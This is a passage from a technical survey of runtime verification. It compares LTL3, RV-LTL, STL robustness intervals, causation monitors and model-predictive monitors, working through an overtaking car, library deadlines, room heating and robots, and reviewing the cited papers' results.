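| Limit of 8 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | true |

The same intervention violates one limit but meets the other. Lanotte uses the case to argue that each alarm should keep the limit that applied when it went off. Otherwise, shortening the limit while an alarm was pending could turn a timely response into a violation.

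Lengthening a limit is also risky because it can remove violations from the record. In the case study, a machine-learning component proposed changing the limit from three steps to eight. Under the longer limit, staff responded in time to 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of the critical ones, which made up about a tenth of the total. The change passed a check that required 90% overall but failed a second check that also required 90% for critical alarms. The data are synthetic and Lanotte chose the response rates, so the example illustrates how an average can hide a failure, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

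Prohibitions can have time limits too, with a different effect. The car in the example draws alongside at sample 3 and is in front at sample 6. Suppose the rule forbade only passes completed within k samples of drawing alongside. The monitor could then reach a verdict on a car that stays alongside for ever, because the attempt would count as abandoned after k samples. With k = 3 the monitor would still catch the car in the example. With k = 2 it would report "true" at sample 5, and the car would get in front one sample later without breaking the rule, so a driver could evade this version by overtaking slowly.

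### What if the trace stopped now?

A "?" verdict can also be refined by asking whether the rule would hold if nothing further happened. The finite-trace LTL of Manna and Pnueli does this by treating the prefix as a complete trace. It needs two versions of "next", because the last state has no following state. Strong next is false there, and weak next is true. "Eventually φ" means that φ holds now or "eventually φ" holds at the next state. This definition uses strong next, so "eventually φ" is false if φ has not occurred by the end of the trace. "Always φ" uses weak next, so it is true if φ has held up to the end.

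In 2003, Cindy Eisner and colleagues proposed two other readings, which Bauer and colleagues compare with this one. When a formula's truth depends on something after the end of the trace, the formula holds under the weak reading but not under the strong one. The two readings differ in how they treat the empty trace, which is all that remains after the last state. It satisfies every formula under the weak reading, even "false", and no formula under the strong reading, not even "true". Negation switches between the two readings, so "not φ" holds weakly if φ does not hold strongly.

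The table below compares the readings on the overtaking rule and the library rule without a deadline. Its last column shows RV-LTL, the logic that Bauer and colleagues built from LTL3 and the finite-trace reading.

| Rule and prefix | Weak | Finite-trace | Strong | LTL3 | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking: b b b r r | true | true | false | ? | presumably true |
| Overtaking: b b b r r r f | false | false | false | false | false |
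| Library: take | true | false | false | ? | presumably false |
| Library: take, return | true | true | false | ? | presumably true |

RV-LTL keeps the LTL3 verdict if it is "true" or "false". If it is "?", RV-LTL uses the finite-trace result and puts "presumably" in front of it. A monitor can run the automata for both logics side by side and combine their outputs. Bauer and colleagues chose this design partly because of how it handles negation. In LTL3, a rule and its opposite can both have the verdict "?", but in RV-LTL, if one is "presumably true", the other is "presumably false". However, the monitor may have to withdraw a "presumably" verdict, but never a "true" or "false" one.

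### Presumably true, one second before the violation

At sample 4, the car's trace b b b r r contains no f. The rule would hold if the drive ended there, so RV-LTL reports "presumably true". It reports the same at sample 5 and "false" at sample 6, so the driver gets no warning before the verdict becomes "false".

The library rule works the opposite way. If the trace ended just after a loan, the book would never come back, so RV-LTL reports "presumably false" until the borrower returns it. That verdict is a useful reminder, but it also applies to someone who borrowed a book a minute ago and has always returned books on time.

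RV-LTL reaches its "presumably" verdicts by evaluating the formula as if nothing more will happen, not by estimating what is likely to happen. That assumption suits a parked car better than one that gains 4 metres every second.

Some safety rules can get the verdict "presumably false", although Amjad and colleagues write that the only presumptive verdict a safety rule can get is "presumably true". If they were right, RV-LTL would add nothing to LTL3 for safety rules, because one could read every "?" as "presumably true". Their claim holds for the overtaking rule as written above, but not for "return the book at the next step", ○return. This is a safety rule because the next step always settles whether it is met. But if the trace stopped now there would be no next step, so the RV-LTL verdict is "presumably false". The library rule with a 14-day deadline is another exception. Its verdict is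 "presumably false" from the day of the loan and becomes "false" on day 14 if the book is still out.

The wording of a rule can therefore decide whether RV-LTL gives a warning. Over infinite traces, ¬○f and ○¬f mean the same, but at the last state of a prefix the first is "presumably true" and the second "presumably false". The prohibition on overtaking can also be turned into a duty to drop back:

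□((b ∧ ○r) ⟹ ○(r U b)).

A car that moves from behind to alongside must now stay alongside until it is behind again. A car that gets in front breaks this rule and the prohibition at the same sample. The two rules differ only for a car that stays alongside forever, which obeys the prohibition but breaks the new rule. With the new wording, RV-LTL reports "presumably false" at samples 3, 4 and 5, so the first warning comes three seconds before the monitor detects the overtaking. The driver who brakes and is behind again at sample 8 gets the same warning from sample 3 to sample 7. On a busy motorway, where cars often draw level and fall back, most of these warnings might concern drivers who were never going to overtake.

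Rules about endless repetition cause a different problem. Amjad and colleagues describe a light that alternates steadily between on and off and must, by rule, be on infinitely often. RV-LTL gives "presumably true" whenever the last observed state is "on" and "presumably false" whenever it is "off", even though the light is working correctly. The rover's patrol would get "presumably false" between any two inspections, however regular they were.

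### Counting the steps

Counting semantics counts how many steps it took to satisfy or violate the formula from each earlier position in the trace, and compares those numbers with the length of the part that is still open. Suppose a borrower returned three earlier books after 6, 9 and 10 days. A fourth book that has been out for 8 days would get a favourable verdict, because the borrower has taken longer before and still returned the book. After 12 days the verdict would become unfavourable, because the wait would be longer than any earlier one. The flashing light would get a favourable verdict even when it is off, since it has always come back on after one step.

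In effect, this method sets a deadline based on past behaviour, so nobody has to choose k. But a borrower who once kept a book for 90 days before returning it would be allowed 90 days the next time. The method also needs earlier cases to compare with. On b b b r r, the car has not tried to overtake before, so there is nothing to count.

### What presumptive verdicts are good for

Presumptive verdicts are most reliable when the trace actually ends. If a test stops or a program shuts down, "presumably false" correctly indicates that the system left a duty unfulfilled. The business-process monitors of Winkler and colleagues divide their inconclusive cases in a similar way, and asking "what if it stopped now?" is reasonable there because every process eventually finishes.

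While the system is still running, these verdicts work best as a list of open duties, such as unreturned books or unanswered alarms. A librarian can use the list to send reminders, and a mistaken reminder does little harm. A fine would be harder to justify on the same evidence, since the borrower may return the book the next day, which would change the verdict.

When a rule prohibits a completed act, "presumably true" means only that the act is not complete yet. A driver at sample 4 needs to know how much time is left. The lead is 1 metre and grows by 4 metres a second, so the car will pass the 5-metre mark in one second. The letters b, r and f don't record the lead or how fast it grows.

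## How are verdicts given on continuous movement?

STL rules use the lead d itself, which the letters b, r and f don't record. Take the rule that during the first 10 seconds the car, while on the right, must never be more than 5 metres ahead:

□[0,10](d ≤ 5).

As before, the car's margin is 20 − 4t, and the rule's robustness is the smallest margin over the whole period. After 4 seconds a monitor has only the margins up to that moment, so it can't calculate the minimum yet, only the highest and lowest values it could still take.

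### Bounds on the final margin

Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, define a robust satisfaction interval (RoSI) for this purpose. Its lower end is the lowest robustness that any continuation of the signal could produce, and its upper end is the highest. The monitor builds the interval from the parts of the rule:

- For a threshold at a time it has already observed, both ends equal the measured margin. For a later time, they are the smallest and largest margins that the signal's range allows.
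- "Not" turns an interval from l to u into one from −u to −l.
- "And" takes the smaller of the two lower ends and the smaller of the two upper ends. "Or" takes the larger ones.
- "Always between a and b seconds" takes the smallest lower end and the smallest upper end that its part has at any time between a and b.
- "Eventually between a and b seconds" takes the largest of each.

The verdict is "violated" if the upper end is below zero, "satisfied" if the lower end is above zero, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The table applies this rule to the car, which keeps gaining 4 metres a second. The last interval column assumes that the lead stays between −50 and 50 metres, so no margin can be below 5 − 50 = −45.

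| Time in seconds | Lead d | Margin | Interval, no limits on d | Interval, d from −50 to 50 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | 20 | −∞ to 20 | −45 to 20 | ? |
| 2 | −7 | 12 | −∞ to 12 | −45 to 12 | ? |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | −∞ to 4 | −45 to 4 | ? |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −∞ to 0 | −45 to 0 | ? |
| 6 | 9 | −4 | −∞ to −4 | −45 to −4 | violated |
| 10 | 25 | −20 | −20 to −20 | −20 to −20 | violated |

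At 4 seconds the smallest margin so far is 4 metres. Later margins can only lower this minimum, so the upper end of the robustness interval is 4. At exactly 5 seconds the upper end is zero, which doesn't show whether the rule is violated, because "at most 5 metres" and "less than 5 metres" have the same robustness. Immediately afterwards the upper end is negative and the rule is violated.

Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2014), in *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness*, explain why such a number is more useful than a bare verdict. Suppose a drone must climb to 600 feet within 5 minutes of a take-off command. With a minute left, a drone 10 feet short is probably less of a worry than one 100 feet short, although a monitor with three verdicts reports "?" for both. But the number doesn't take speed into account. At 4 seconds, a car that has settled 1 metre ahead has the same interval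 as the car in the example, which will break the rule a second later.

### Why "always" has to wait

Suppose the driver brakes after 4 seconds. The lead is 3 metres at 5 seconds, then 2, −2, −6, −10 and −14 metres over the next five seconds. The smallest margin is 2 metres, so the upper end of the interval stays at 2 from 5 seconds on. The lower end stays at −45 until the 10 seconds are over, then jumps to 2. The monitor reports "satisfied" only then. At 9 seconds the car is 10 metres behind and would have to gain more than 15 metres in one second to break the rule. The monitor can't rule that out without a model of how cars move, which the next section adds.

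Every "always" rule has this difficulty. While any moment is still to come, the lower end of the interval can't be higher than the worst margin possible at that moment. Limits on the signal's values narrow the interval, as replacing −∞ with −45 does here, but they confirm the rule early only if the signal can't cross the threshold at all. For example, if the lead can't exceed 50 metres, the rule "d is always at most 60" is satisfied from the start. Such limits can also settle some parts of a long rule in advance.

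"Eventually" works the other way round. The statement ◇[0,10](d ≥ 5) means that the car gets at least 5 metres ahead at some point in the 10 seconds. If d has no limits, the statement's interval at 4 seconds runs from −4 to ∞. The monitor can report "satisfied" just after 5 seconds, but it could not report "violated" before the 10 seconds are over.

The rules given by Deshmukh and colleagues do not produce the exact interval when two parts of a rule depend on the same future value, although they state that the interval is always exact. Suppose the lead at 10 seconds must be at most 5 metres or at least 0 metres. Every possible lead meets this condition, and the worst one, 2.5 metres, meets it by 2.5 metres, so the exact lower end is 2.5 from the start. But the monitor evaluates the two parts separately, gets lower ends of −45 and −50, and takes the larger, −45. It therefore reports "?" for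 10 seconds, even though the rule cannot be broken. The interval is still safe to use, because it can be too wide but never too narrow. In LTL3, too, combining the verdicts on the parts can fail to give the correct verdict on the whole rule.

### What the monitor has to store

Some rules need values from beyond the period they name. Take

□[0,10]◇[0,2](d ≤ −5),

which requires that at every moment of the first 10 seconds, the car is at least 5 metres back either then or within the next 2 seconds. In effect, it may not stay level or ahead for longer than 2 seconds. The rule's time horizon, calculated as for the library deadlines, is 10 + 2 = 12 seconds.

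Deshmukh and colleagues calculate a horizon for each part of the rule, starting with the whole rule and working inward. The monitor needs the value of the whole rule only at time 0, the value of the "eventually" part from 0 to 10 seconds, and the threshold from 0 to 12 seconds. It can ignore any sample outside these periods. Dokhanchi and colleagues assume a fixed sampling rate and count the horizon in samples, so 12 seconds at ten samples a second is 120 samples.

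For each part of the rule, the program keeps a list of intervals, one for each relevant time. When a sample arrives, it replaces the threshold's interval for that time with the measured margin. It then updates only the parts whose inputs have changed, one level at a time, up to the whole rule.

In the example the margin is now −5 − d, and its values at samples 0 to 5 are 10, 6, 2, −2, −6 and −10. Each row below shows the best margin in a window of 2 seconds, using the samples only:

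| Window in seconds | After sample 4 | After sample 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 to 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 to 5 | −2 to 45 | −2 |
| Upper end for the whole rule | 2 | −2 |

After sample 4, the car could still drop back in time. After sample 5, the window from 3 to 5 seconds is complete and the car was never far enough back during it, so the monitor reports "violated". This verdict comes one sample earlier than for the rule d ≤ 5, but only because the two rules forbid different things. A driver who brakes after sample 4 and is behind again at sample 8 also breaks this rule, without ever getting in front.

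The program uses a method by Daniel Lemire that avoids searching each window from scratch by storing only the values that could still become the maximum. When a new value arrives, the program deletes every older value that is no larger, since the new one will stay in the window longer. The first value in the list is then the current maximum. The program keeps separate lists for the upper and lower ends.

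Some rules without time limits also need little memory. For "d is always at most 5", the program stores only the smallest margin so far. For "again and again" (□◇), the method of Deshmukh and colleagues stores nothing, because their formula reduces to the latest margin. The formula treats the signal as if it had ended at the latest sample, so it would misjudge a correctly flashing light whenever the light is off, as RV-LTL does.

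### Stopping a test early

Deshmukh and colleagues wanted to save simulation time by stopping each test of a rule as soon as the verdict was conclusive. Their first test used a model of a diesel engine's air system, which has more than 3,000 blocks and needs 5 seconds of computing for each second of operation. They checked two rules with several undisclosed parameter settings and ran 1,000 simulations for each. One rule limits how far a signal may overshoot, and the other requires it to settle soon after a large deviation.

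| Rule and setting | Runs stopped early | Hours without early stopping | Hours with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot, first | 801 | 33.4 | 26.2 |
| Overshoot, second | 239 | 33.4 | 30.6 |
| Overshoot, third | 0 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| Settling, first | 595 | 33.4 | 27.0 |
| Settling, second | 417 | 33.4 | 30.6 |

With the first setting, the monitor stopped four in five runs early but cut the time by only 22%, so the stopped runs were, on average, almost three quarters complete. Deshmukh and colleagues chose the third setting so that no run could stop early, which isolated the time spent on monitoring. This was less than 0.2% of the simulation time.

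The second test used student programs for a simulated robot. An automatic grader checks these programs for typical faults, and one of its formulas describes a robot that keeps touching an obstacle for 5 seconds at some point in the first minute. If this formula is satisfied, the program has the fault, and the monitor can report it as soon as the contact has lasted 5 seconds.

The paper reports that early stopping saved more than 10% of the simulation time in most cases, with an overhead below 1%. But by its own figures, savings exceeded 10% in only four of the nine grading tests and ranged from almost nothing to 24%. In one test, the monitor used about 25 minutes of computing to save 6 minutes of simulation. Still, in eight of the tests, updating the stored intervals was about 45 to 84 times faster than recalculating everything at each step, and in the ninth it was about 13 times faster.

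### When one violation hides the next

For an engineer who stops at the first violation, it doesn't matter what the interval does afterwards. It matters for a car that drives on. Suppose the rule d ≤ 5 applies for 30 seconds. The driver overtakes on the right, drops back behind the other vehicle and then overtakes it on the right again:

| Time in seconds | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
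|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead d | 1 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 1 | −6 | −6 | 1 | 9 |
| Upper end of the interval | 4 | −4 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Current margin | 4 | −4 | −8 | −4 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 4 | −4 |

The interval's upper end changes with the car's movement until the worst moment, at 8 seconds, and then stays fixed, so it doesn't show that the driver dropped back or that the second overtaking took place. The interval was designed to bound the robustness of the whole 30 seconds, which is already at most −8. The four-state monitor for the letters has the same limitation, because it can never leave state D.

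In *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) call this masking. They mention a communication-protocol monitor that has to detect every violation, and a speed monitor that warns drivers as they approach a limit. Neither works if its output freezes after the first serious breach.

One remedy is to restart the monitor after a violation. This finds both overtakings, but between restarts the upper end can still only fall, so the output doesn't show a violation becoming less severe. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (Ahmad, Vasile and colleagues, 2023) uses a related logic and replaces the minimum with averages. Once a rule is violated, it averages the negative margins and counts positive ones as zero. In the example, sampled once a second, the negative margins add up to −30 after the first overtaking and −34 at 20 seconds,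 so the output shows the second overtaking too. But the total can't rise again when the driver drops back, and it doesn't give the size of the worst breach.

Zhang and colleagues instead ask whether the present moment contributes to a violation. Their first monitor collects a list of causes, each consisting of a threshold and a time. At each moment it reports whether the present signal values have just become a cause of a violation, a cause of a satisfaction, or neither. Their second monitor outputs a number, the causation distance, which measures how far the present values are from contributing to a violation and is negative when they do contribute.

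For the rule d ≤ 5, the causation distance is the current margin in the last row of the table. The method becomes useful with nested rules. In one of the paper's examples, a car that goes faster than 10 must start to slow down within 5 time units. It exceeds 10 at time 20 and keeps accelerating until time 30. The ordinary monitor reports a violation at time 25 and keeps that verdict. The causation monitors also report a violation at 25, but they show that it ends at 30, when the car begins to slow down. The causation distance is −3 at time 30 and 5 at time 35.

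Zhang and colleagues prove that the upper end of the ordinary interval is always the smallest causation distance so far, so the new monitor loses no information but can't detect the first violation any sooner than the ordinary one. In the overtaking example, both numbers become negative just after 5 seconds.

To measure how long monitoring takes, Zhang and colleagues ran four rules on simulated models of an engine's fuel control and an automatic transmission, with ten input signals for each rule. The table gives the average times in milliseconds.

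| Rule | Ordinary interval | With restarts | List of causes | Causation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel mixture always close to its target | 14.6 | 8.8 | 36.9 | 15.1 |
| No long deviation from the target | 26.8 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 27.4 |
| Recovery within 2 time units of a large deviation | 42.0 | 45.5 | 48.4 | 81.0 |
| Engine speed low soon after high road speed | 16.7 | 24.0 | 96.1 | 31.2 |

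Computing the causation distance took hardly any longer than computing the ordinary interval for the first two rules, and nearly twice as long for the other two. Even then it took less than 8% of the total running time, most of which went into the simulation. Listing the causes was slower in three of the four cases, and the time it took was much less predictable. For the transmission rule it took 17 milliseconds on one signal and 253 on another. A car's computer has to finish each step before the next sample arrives, so an occasional slow run could be a bigger problem than a higher average. The experiments used a laptop and only four rules, so they don't show how the monitors would perform in a vehicle.

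### Between two samples

STL rules apply at every moment, but a monitor only receives samples. Deshmukh and colleagues fill the gaps by assuming each value stays the same until the next sample. A monitor that samples once a second therefore treats the lead as 5 metres from 5 to 6 seconds. It reports the violation at 6 seconds, when the car is already 9 metres ahead.

Sampling can also miss a violation. Suppose a rule limits a car's lead over another vehicle to 5 metres, and the lead is 4 metres at two samples taken a second apart. If the car can gain or lose 4 metres a second on the other vehicle, it could have gained for half a second and fallen back for the other half. Its lead would then have peaked at 6 metres, breaking the rule between samples.

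More generally, let the samples be Δ seconds apart, let d₁ and d₂ be the leads at two successive samples, and let v be the highest speed difference in either direction. The lead in between can reach

(d₁ + d₂ + vΔ) / 2,

which is at most vΔ/2 above the larger of the two. With v = 4 and one sample a second, a margin of more than 2 metres at every sample rules out a hidden violation. At ten samples a second, 0.2 metres is enough. Real cars can't switch instantly from gaining to falling back, so these figures are cautious. If the speed difference changes by at most a metres per second every second, the hidden rise is no more than aΔ²/8. For a = 8 this is 1 metre at one sample a second and 1 centimetre at ten.

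Sampling can cause the opposite error in rules with "eventually". Under the 2-second rule, a car might drop back far enough after one sample and catch up again before the next. The monitor would miss this and report a violation that never happened. A "violated" verdict is supposed to be final, but here it depends on the assumption about the gaps between samples. For d ≤ 5, the monitor reports a violation only after it has measured a lead above 5 metres, so gaps can delay or hide a violation but can't cause a false report.

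Measurement errors can make a monitor report a violation that did not happen. The robustness shows how large an error the verdict can tolerate. With a margin of 4 metres, a sensor error of 1 metre does not change the verdict. Near the threshold, the same error shifts the verdict a quarter of a second earlier or later, because the car gains 4 metres a second.

More frequent sampling removes most of the delay. At ten samples a second, the monitor reports the overtaking at 5.1 seconds, when the lead is 5.4 metres. But with accurate measurements, the monitor cannot give this verdict before the car passes the 5-metre mark, however often it samples.

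## How much earlier can a model of the system settle the verdict?

At 4.9 seconds the car in the example is 4.6 metres ahead and still gaining 4 metres a second. Ordinary brakes could not keep its lead from exceeding 5 metres. A monitor for the rule □[0,10](d ≤ 5) still outputs "?", because it allows for continuations in which the car stops gaining instantly. A monitor that uses a model of how the car moves can exclude those continuations and reach its verdict sooner.

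### Counting only possible continuations

A predictive monitor uses the same three verdicts as an LTL3 monitor but checks only the continuations that a model allows. It reports "true" if all of these satisfy the rule, "false" if all of them violate it, and "?" if the model allows both kinds.

*Runtime Verification with Predictive Semantics* (Zhang, Leucker and Dong, 2012) introduced this reading of LTL. If the model allows every trace, the verdicts are the same as in LTL3. A verdict of "true" before the system has done anything means that every behaviour of the model obeys the rule, which is what engineers try to prove by model checking. In *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, Leucker therefore proposed using a predictive semantics to unify the two methods.

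To build the monitor, a program takes LTL3's automata for the rule and its negation and combines each with an automaton for the model. Each product accepts a trace only if both of its automata do, so the emptiness checks now cover only continuations that the model allows. As before, the verdict is "false" if the product with the rule accepts no continuation of the prefix, and "true" if the product with the negation accepts none.

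In the car example, the letter r now covers only the time when the driver can still brake soon enough. A new letter c, for "committed", means that the car is still alongside but braking can no longer keep it from getting in front. A calculation below puts the change from r to c at a lead of 1 metre, so the trace becomes b b b r r c f. If the model allows only c or f after c, and never more than two c's in a row, every continuation of b b b r r c reaches f. The verdict is then "false" at sample 5, one sample earlier than without the model. If the model didn't limit the number of c's, the car could stay alongside for ever without breaking the rule, so the verdict at sample 5 would still be "?".

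### A rover that follows its model

*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a predictive monitor for robots. Its models are written in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a language that describes a system as processes taking part in events. Engineers may already have such a model from the design stage. A tool called Varanus first checks whether each new event is possible in the model's current state, and rejects the trace if it isn't. It passes accepted events to the predictive monitor, which uses an automaton made from the same model. A "rejected" verdict means that the robot has left the model, not that it has broken the rule. The monitor needs this extra verdict because a prefix that doesn't fit the model has no allowed continuations, so "true" and "false" would both apply.

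The case study is a rover that measures radiation at five waypoints in a simulated nuclear waste store. After an orange or red reading it should return to the entry point and abort the mission. Ferrando and colleagues compared the event at which the monitor reached its verdict with the event that made the outcome explicit:

| Mission | Rule | Verdict | Predicted at event | Explicit at event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
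| No hazard | Complete the mission | true | 25 | 25 |
| No hazard | Visit all five waypoints | true | 17 | 25 |
| Red reading | Complete the mission | false | 9 | 11 |
| Red reading | Abort after a hazard | true | 10 | 11 |
| Orange reading | Complete the mission | false | 13 | 15 |

The largest gain, eight events, does not come from the model. An ordinary LTL3 monitor would also have reported "true" when the rover visited the last waypoint, and the gain is measured from there to the end of the mission. The model matters more for "complete the mission" than the gain of two events suggests. This rule has no deadline, so without a model no prefix could ever violate it. With the model, the monitor reports a violation as soon as the rover measures dangerous radiation. The verdict on the abort rule comes one event later, so at event 9 the model apparently still allowed a future with neither completion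 nor abort.

Over 27 runs, monitoring took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event, most of it for prediction. This time rises steeply with the size of the model. On artificial, densely connected models, prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds per event with 10 states, 65 with 100 states and more than 700 with 200 states. The largest models also took about six and a half minutes to prepare. In another artificial test, one event fixed the outcome and a chain of forced events followed. With 20 forced events, the monitor gave its verdict 21 events early. This confirms that the program works as designed, but a real system benefits only if its behaviour contains such chains.

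### Working backwards from a deadline

A finite automaton can't list every possible value of a temperature or a car's lead. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead use an equation, x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), which gives the next state from the present state x and a control input u. The input could be a heater setting or the pressure on a brake pedal. A prefix is

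- violated, if no sequence of inputs leads to a trace that satisfies the rule;
- feasible, if at least one sequence does;
- satisfied, if every sequence does.

In one of their case studies, a heater must bring a room to between 20 and 25 °C at some point in the first 8 minutes, then keep it there from minute 10 to minute 15. With the heater valve closed, a temperature of x becomes 0.94x after a minute. With the valve fully open, it becomes 0.86x + 4.4. To reach 20 degrees at minute 8, the room must therefore be at (20 − 4.4)/0.86 = 18.1 degrees or more at minute 7. The same calculation then gives the limit for minute 6, and so on:

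| Minute | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest temperature that still allows success, in °C | 10.5 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 18.1 | 20.0 |

Each step computes a one-step feasible set, written Υ(S): all states from which some input leads into the set S at the next moment. For a rule with several parts, the program also has to record which parts are unfinished. Let I be the unfinished parts at time k, and I′ the parts that remain unfinished afterwards. The feasible set is then

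X(k, I) = ⋃ [ H(k, I, I′) ∩ Υ(X(k+1, I′)) ],

where the union runs over every possible I′, and H contains the states that change the list from I to I′ without breaking any part of the rule. In words, the present state must do what the rule requires now, and some input must lead to a state from which the system can do the rest.

A program computes all these sets before the system starts. While the system runs, the monitor checks whether the current state belongs to the right set. If not, it reports "violated". Otherwise, it crosses off any parts of the rule that the state completes. It doesn't need to store earlier states. To report "satisfied", it uses similar sets, containing only states from which every input leads to success. At minute 14, for example, any temperature between about 21.3 and 23.9 degrees is enough, because no valve setting can then push the room out of the range by minute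 15.

The table gives some of the verdicts from the case studies. Without a model, a monitor would have had to wait for the deadline unless another part of the rule failed first.

| Task | Verdict with the model | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Warm the room | violated at 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Keep the room warm | satisfied at 14 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Visit three areas with a robot, first path | violated at 13.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
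| Visit three areas with a robot, second path | violated at 9.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Bring one spacecraft close to another | violated at 9.5 minutes | 30 minutes |

Yu and colleagues chose these simulated runs to illustrate the method, so the gains are possible but may not be typical. The robot's three visits share the same time interval, and a preliminary version of the method could not handle such overlaps (*Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2022).

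For complicated systems, a program can only approximate the feasible sets. A set that is too large makes the monitor miss violations, and one that is too small makes it raise false alarms, which Yu and colleagues consider the better error in safety-critical systems. Approximation can also lose positive verdicts. Yu and colleagues report that at minute 13 no temperature guarantees success whatever the valve does, but their equation gives a narrow band of such temperatures, from about 22.64 to 22.73 degrees. The number of sets grows only in proportion to the length of the rule, but the computation for each may grow exponentially with the number of variables in the state.

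### How long braking can still help

For the car, the state consists of its lead d and its relative speed v, the rate at which the lead grows. Suppose the driver can reduce the relative speed by at most 2 m/s every second. From 4 m/s, full braking takes 2 seconds to stop the car gaining, and in that time it gains another

v²/(2a) = 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres.

The driver can therefore keep the lead to 5 metres only by braking fully before the lead exceeds 1 metre. The car reaches that lead at 4 seconds, which is the point of no return, the latest moment at which braking can still prevent the violation. Just afterwards, a predictive monitor can report "violated", one second before a monitor without the model can.

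The model also lowers the upper bound on the rule's robustness. The bound of Deshmukh and colleagues assumes that the lead might stop growing at any moment, while the best attainable robustness includes the 4 metres that the car gains under full braking:

| Time in seconds | Lead d | Upper bound without a model | Best attainable robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | −7 | 12 | 8 |
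| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −4 |
| 6 | 9 | −4 | −8 |

At 4 seconds, the model-free margin of 4 metres looks comfortable. In fact, even perfect braking leaves no margin at all.

The backward calculation gives the same limit. With one sample a second, a car gaining 4 m/s may be up to 5 metres ahead at sample 10, when the rule ends. At sample 9 the limit is 2 metres, because the car gains 3 metres during one second of full braking. At every earlier sample it is 1 metre. The car is exactly on the limit at sample 4 and 4 metres beyond it at sample 5, so the sampled monitor reports "violated" at sample 5 instead of sample 6. These sets limit the lead only at the samples, so they can miss a peak between samples, here by no more than 0.25 metres.

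If the model is right, a verdict of "violated" means that no input in the model can still prevent the violation. Yu and colleagues write that an earlier verdict may leave more time for corrective action, but after "violated" that time is useful for other things, such as rescheduling a spacecraft's mission or warning the driver of the other vehicle. Preventing the overtaking requires action while the verdict is still "?", and the feasible set shows how close the car is to the limit.

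The same calculations can show when a monitor doesn't need to take an observation. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine*, designed a monitor that sets the time of its next observation and leaves its sensors off until then. If the car can also increase its relative speed by at most 2 m/s every second, it can't pass the point of no return in the first 1.4 seconds, so the monitor could skip sample 1 without delaying any verdict.

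### Rules inside rules

The method of Yu and colleagues excludes rules in which one temporal operator contains another. An example is □[0,10]◇[0,5](20 ≤ x ≤ 25), which requires that at every minute from 0 to 10, the room is comfortable either then or within the next 5 minutes. A list of unfinished parts isn't enough for this rule, because a new 5-minute limit starts every minute.

Suppose the room is at 17 degrees at minute 13. If it was last comfortable at minute 8, it must be comfortable again by minute 14. Even with the heater fully on, it will reach only 19.0 degrees by then, so the prefix is violated. If it was last comfortable at minute 9, it has until minute 15 and can reach 20.8 degrees. The verdict therefore depends on when the room was last comfortable as well as on its current temperature.

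In *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic*, Han, Li and Yin (2025) solve this by storing a vector for each basic condition in the rule. Each entry stands for one moment and is 1 if the condition held then, 0 if it didn't, and "?" if the moment is still to come. The monitor combines these vectors according to the rule's structure. A program computes a feasible set in advance for every vector that could occur.

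Han and colleagues tested the comfort rule on two simulated temperature traces that were identical until minute 13. At that minute, one trace was inside the feasible set and the other was outside it, so the monitor reported a violation only for the second. In their other case study, a robot must visit one area within 6 seconds, and must also reach another within 6 seconds and stay there for 2 more. One robot started so far away that the monitor reported "violated" at time 0. Another could still have completed the task during the first 3 seconds, but no longer could at 4 seconds.

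They prove that their monitor raises no false alarms and misses no violations, but the proof requires an exact model and exact feasible sets. They give no computing times and acknowledge that the advance computation is still difficult for highly nonlinear systems and long rules. Even the comfort rule can produce a large table. By minute 13, the 13 earlier readings can form 7,617 different histories without six uncomfortable minutes in a row, and the published algorithm assigns a set to each. For this rule, storing the number of minutes since the room was last comfortable would be enough.

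### Can avoid, will avoid, can be sure to avoid

When a monitor of this kind reports "feasible", some sequence of inputs would still satisfy the rule, but the driver may not choose it. At 3 seconds the car is 3 metres behind and the prefix is feasible, even if the driver does not intend to brake.

To predict what the driver will do, the model has to include the driver's policy. If the policy is to hold the present speed whatever happens, the monitor can report "violated" at time 0, even though braking would still work for another 4 seconds. If the policy is to brake fully when the two vehicles are level, and then stay behind, the monitor can report "satisfied" at time 0. The CSP model of Ferrando and colleagues also includes a policy. After a red reading, the rover could physically drive on to the next waypoint, but in the model it turns back. The verdict that the mission will fail therefore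 depends on the rover behaving as modelled, as they point out.

The braking calculation also assumes that the other vehicle holds its speed. If that vehicle may slow down by up to 1 m/s every second, the driver can count on reducing the relative speed by only 1 m/s every second, and needs 4²/2 = 8 metres instead of 4. To be sure of obeying the rule, the driver must begin braking by 3 seconds, when the car is still 3 metres behind. A driver who begins between 3 and 4 seconds can avoid the violation only if the other vehicle doesn't slow down too much. The equation of Yu and colleagues has only one input, so it cannot represent a second driver. A later section treats such cases as games against an environment.

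### Wrong models and loose ones

Suppose the monitor assumes maximum relative braking of 2 m/s², but the real limit is different:

| Real limit in m/s² | Distance needed in metres | Real point of no return | Error in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wet road) | 8 | 3 seconds | "?" lasts 1 second too long |
| 2 | 4 | 4 seconds | none |
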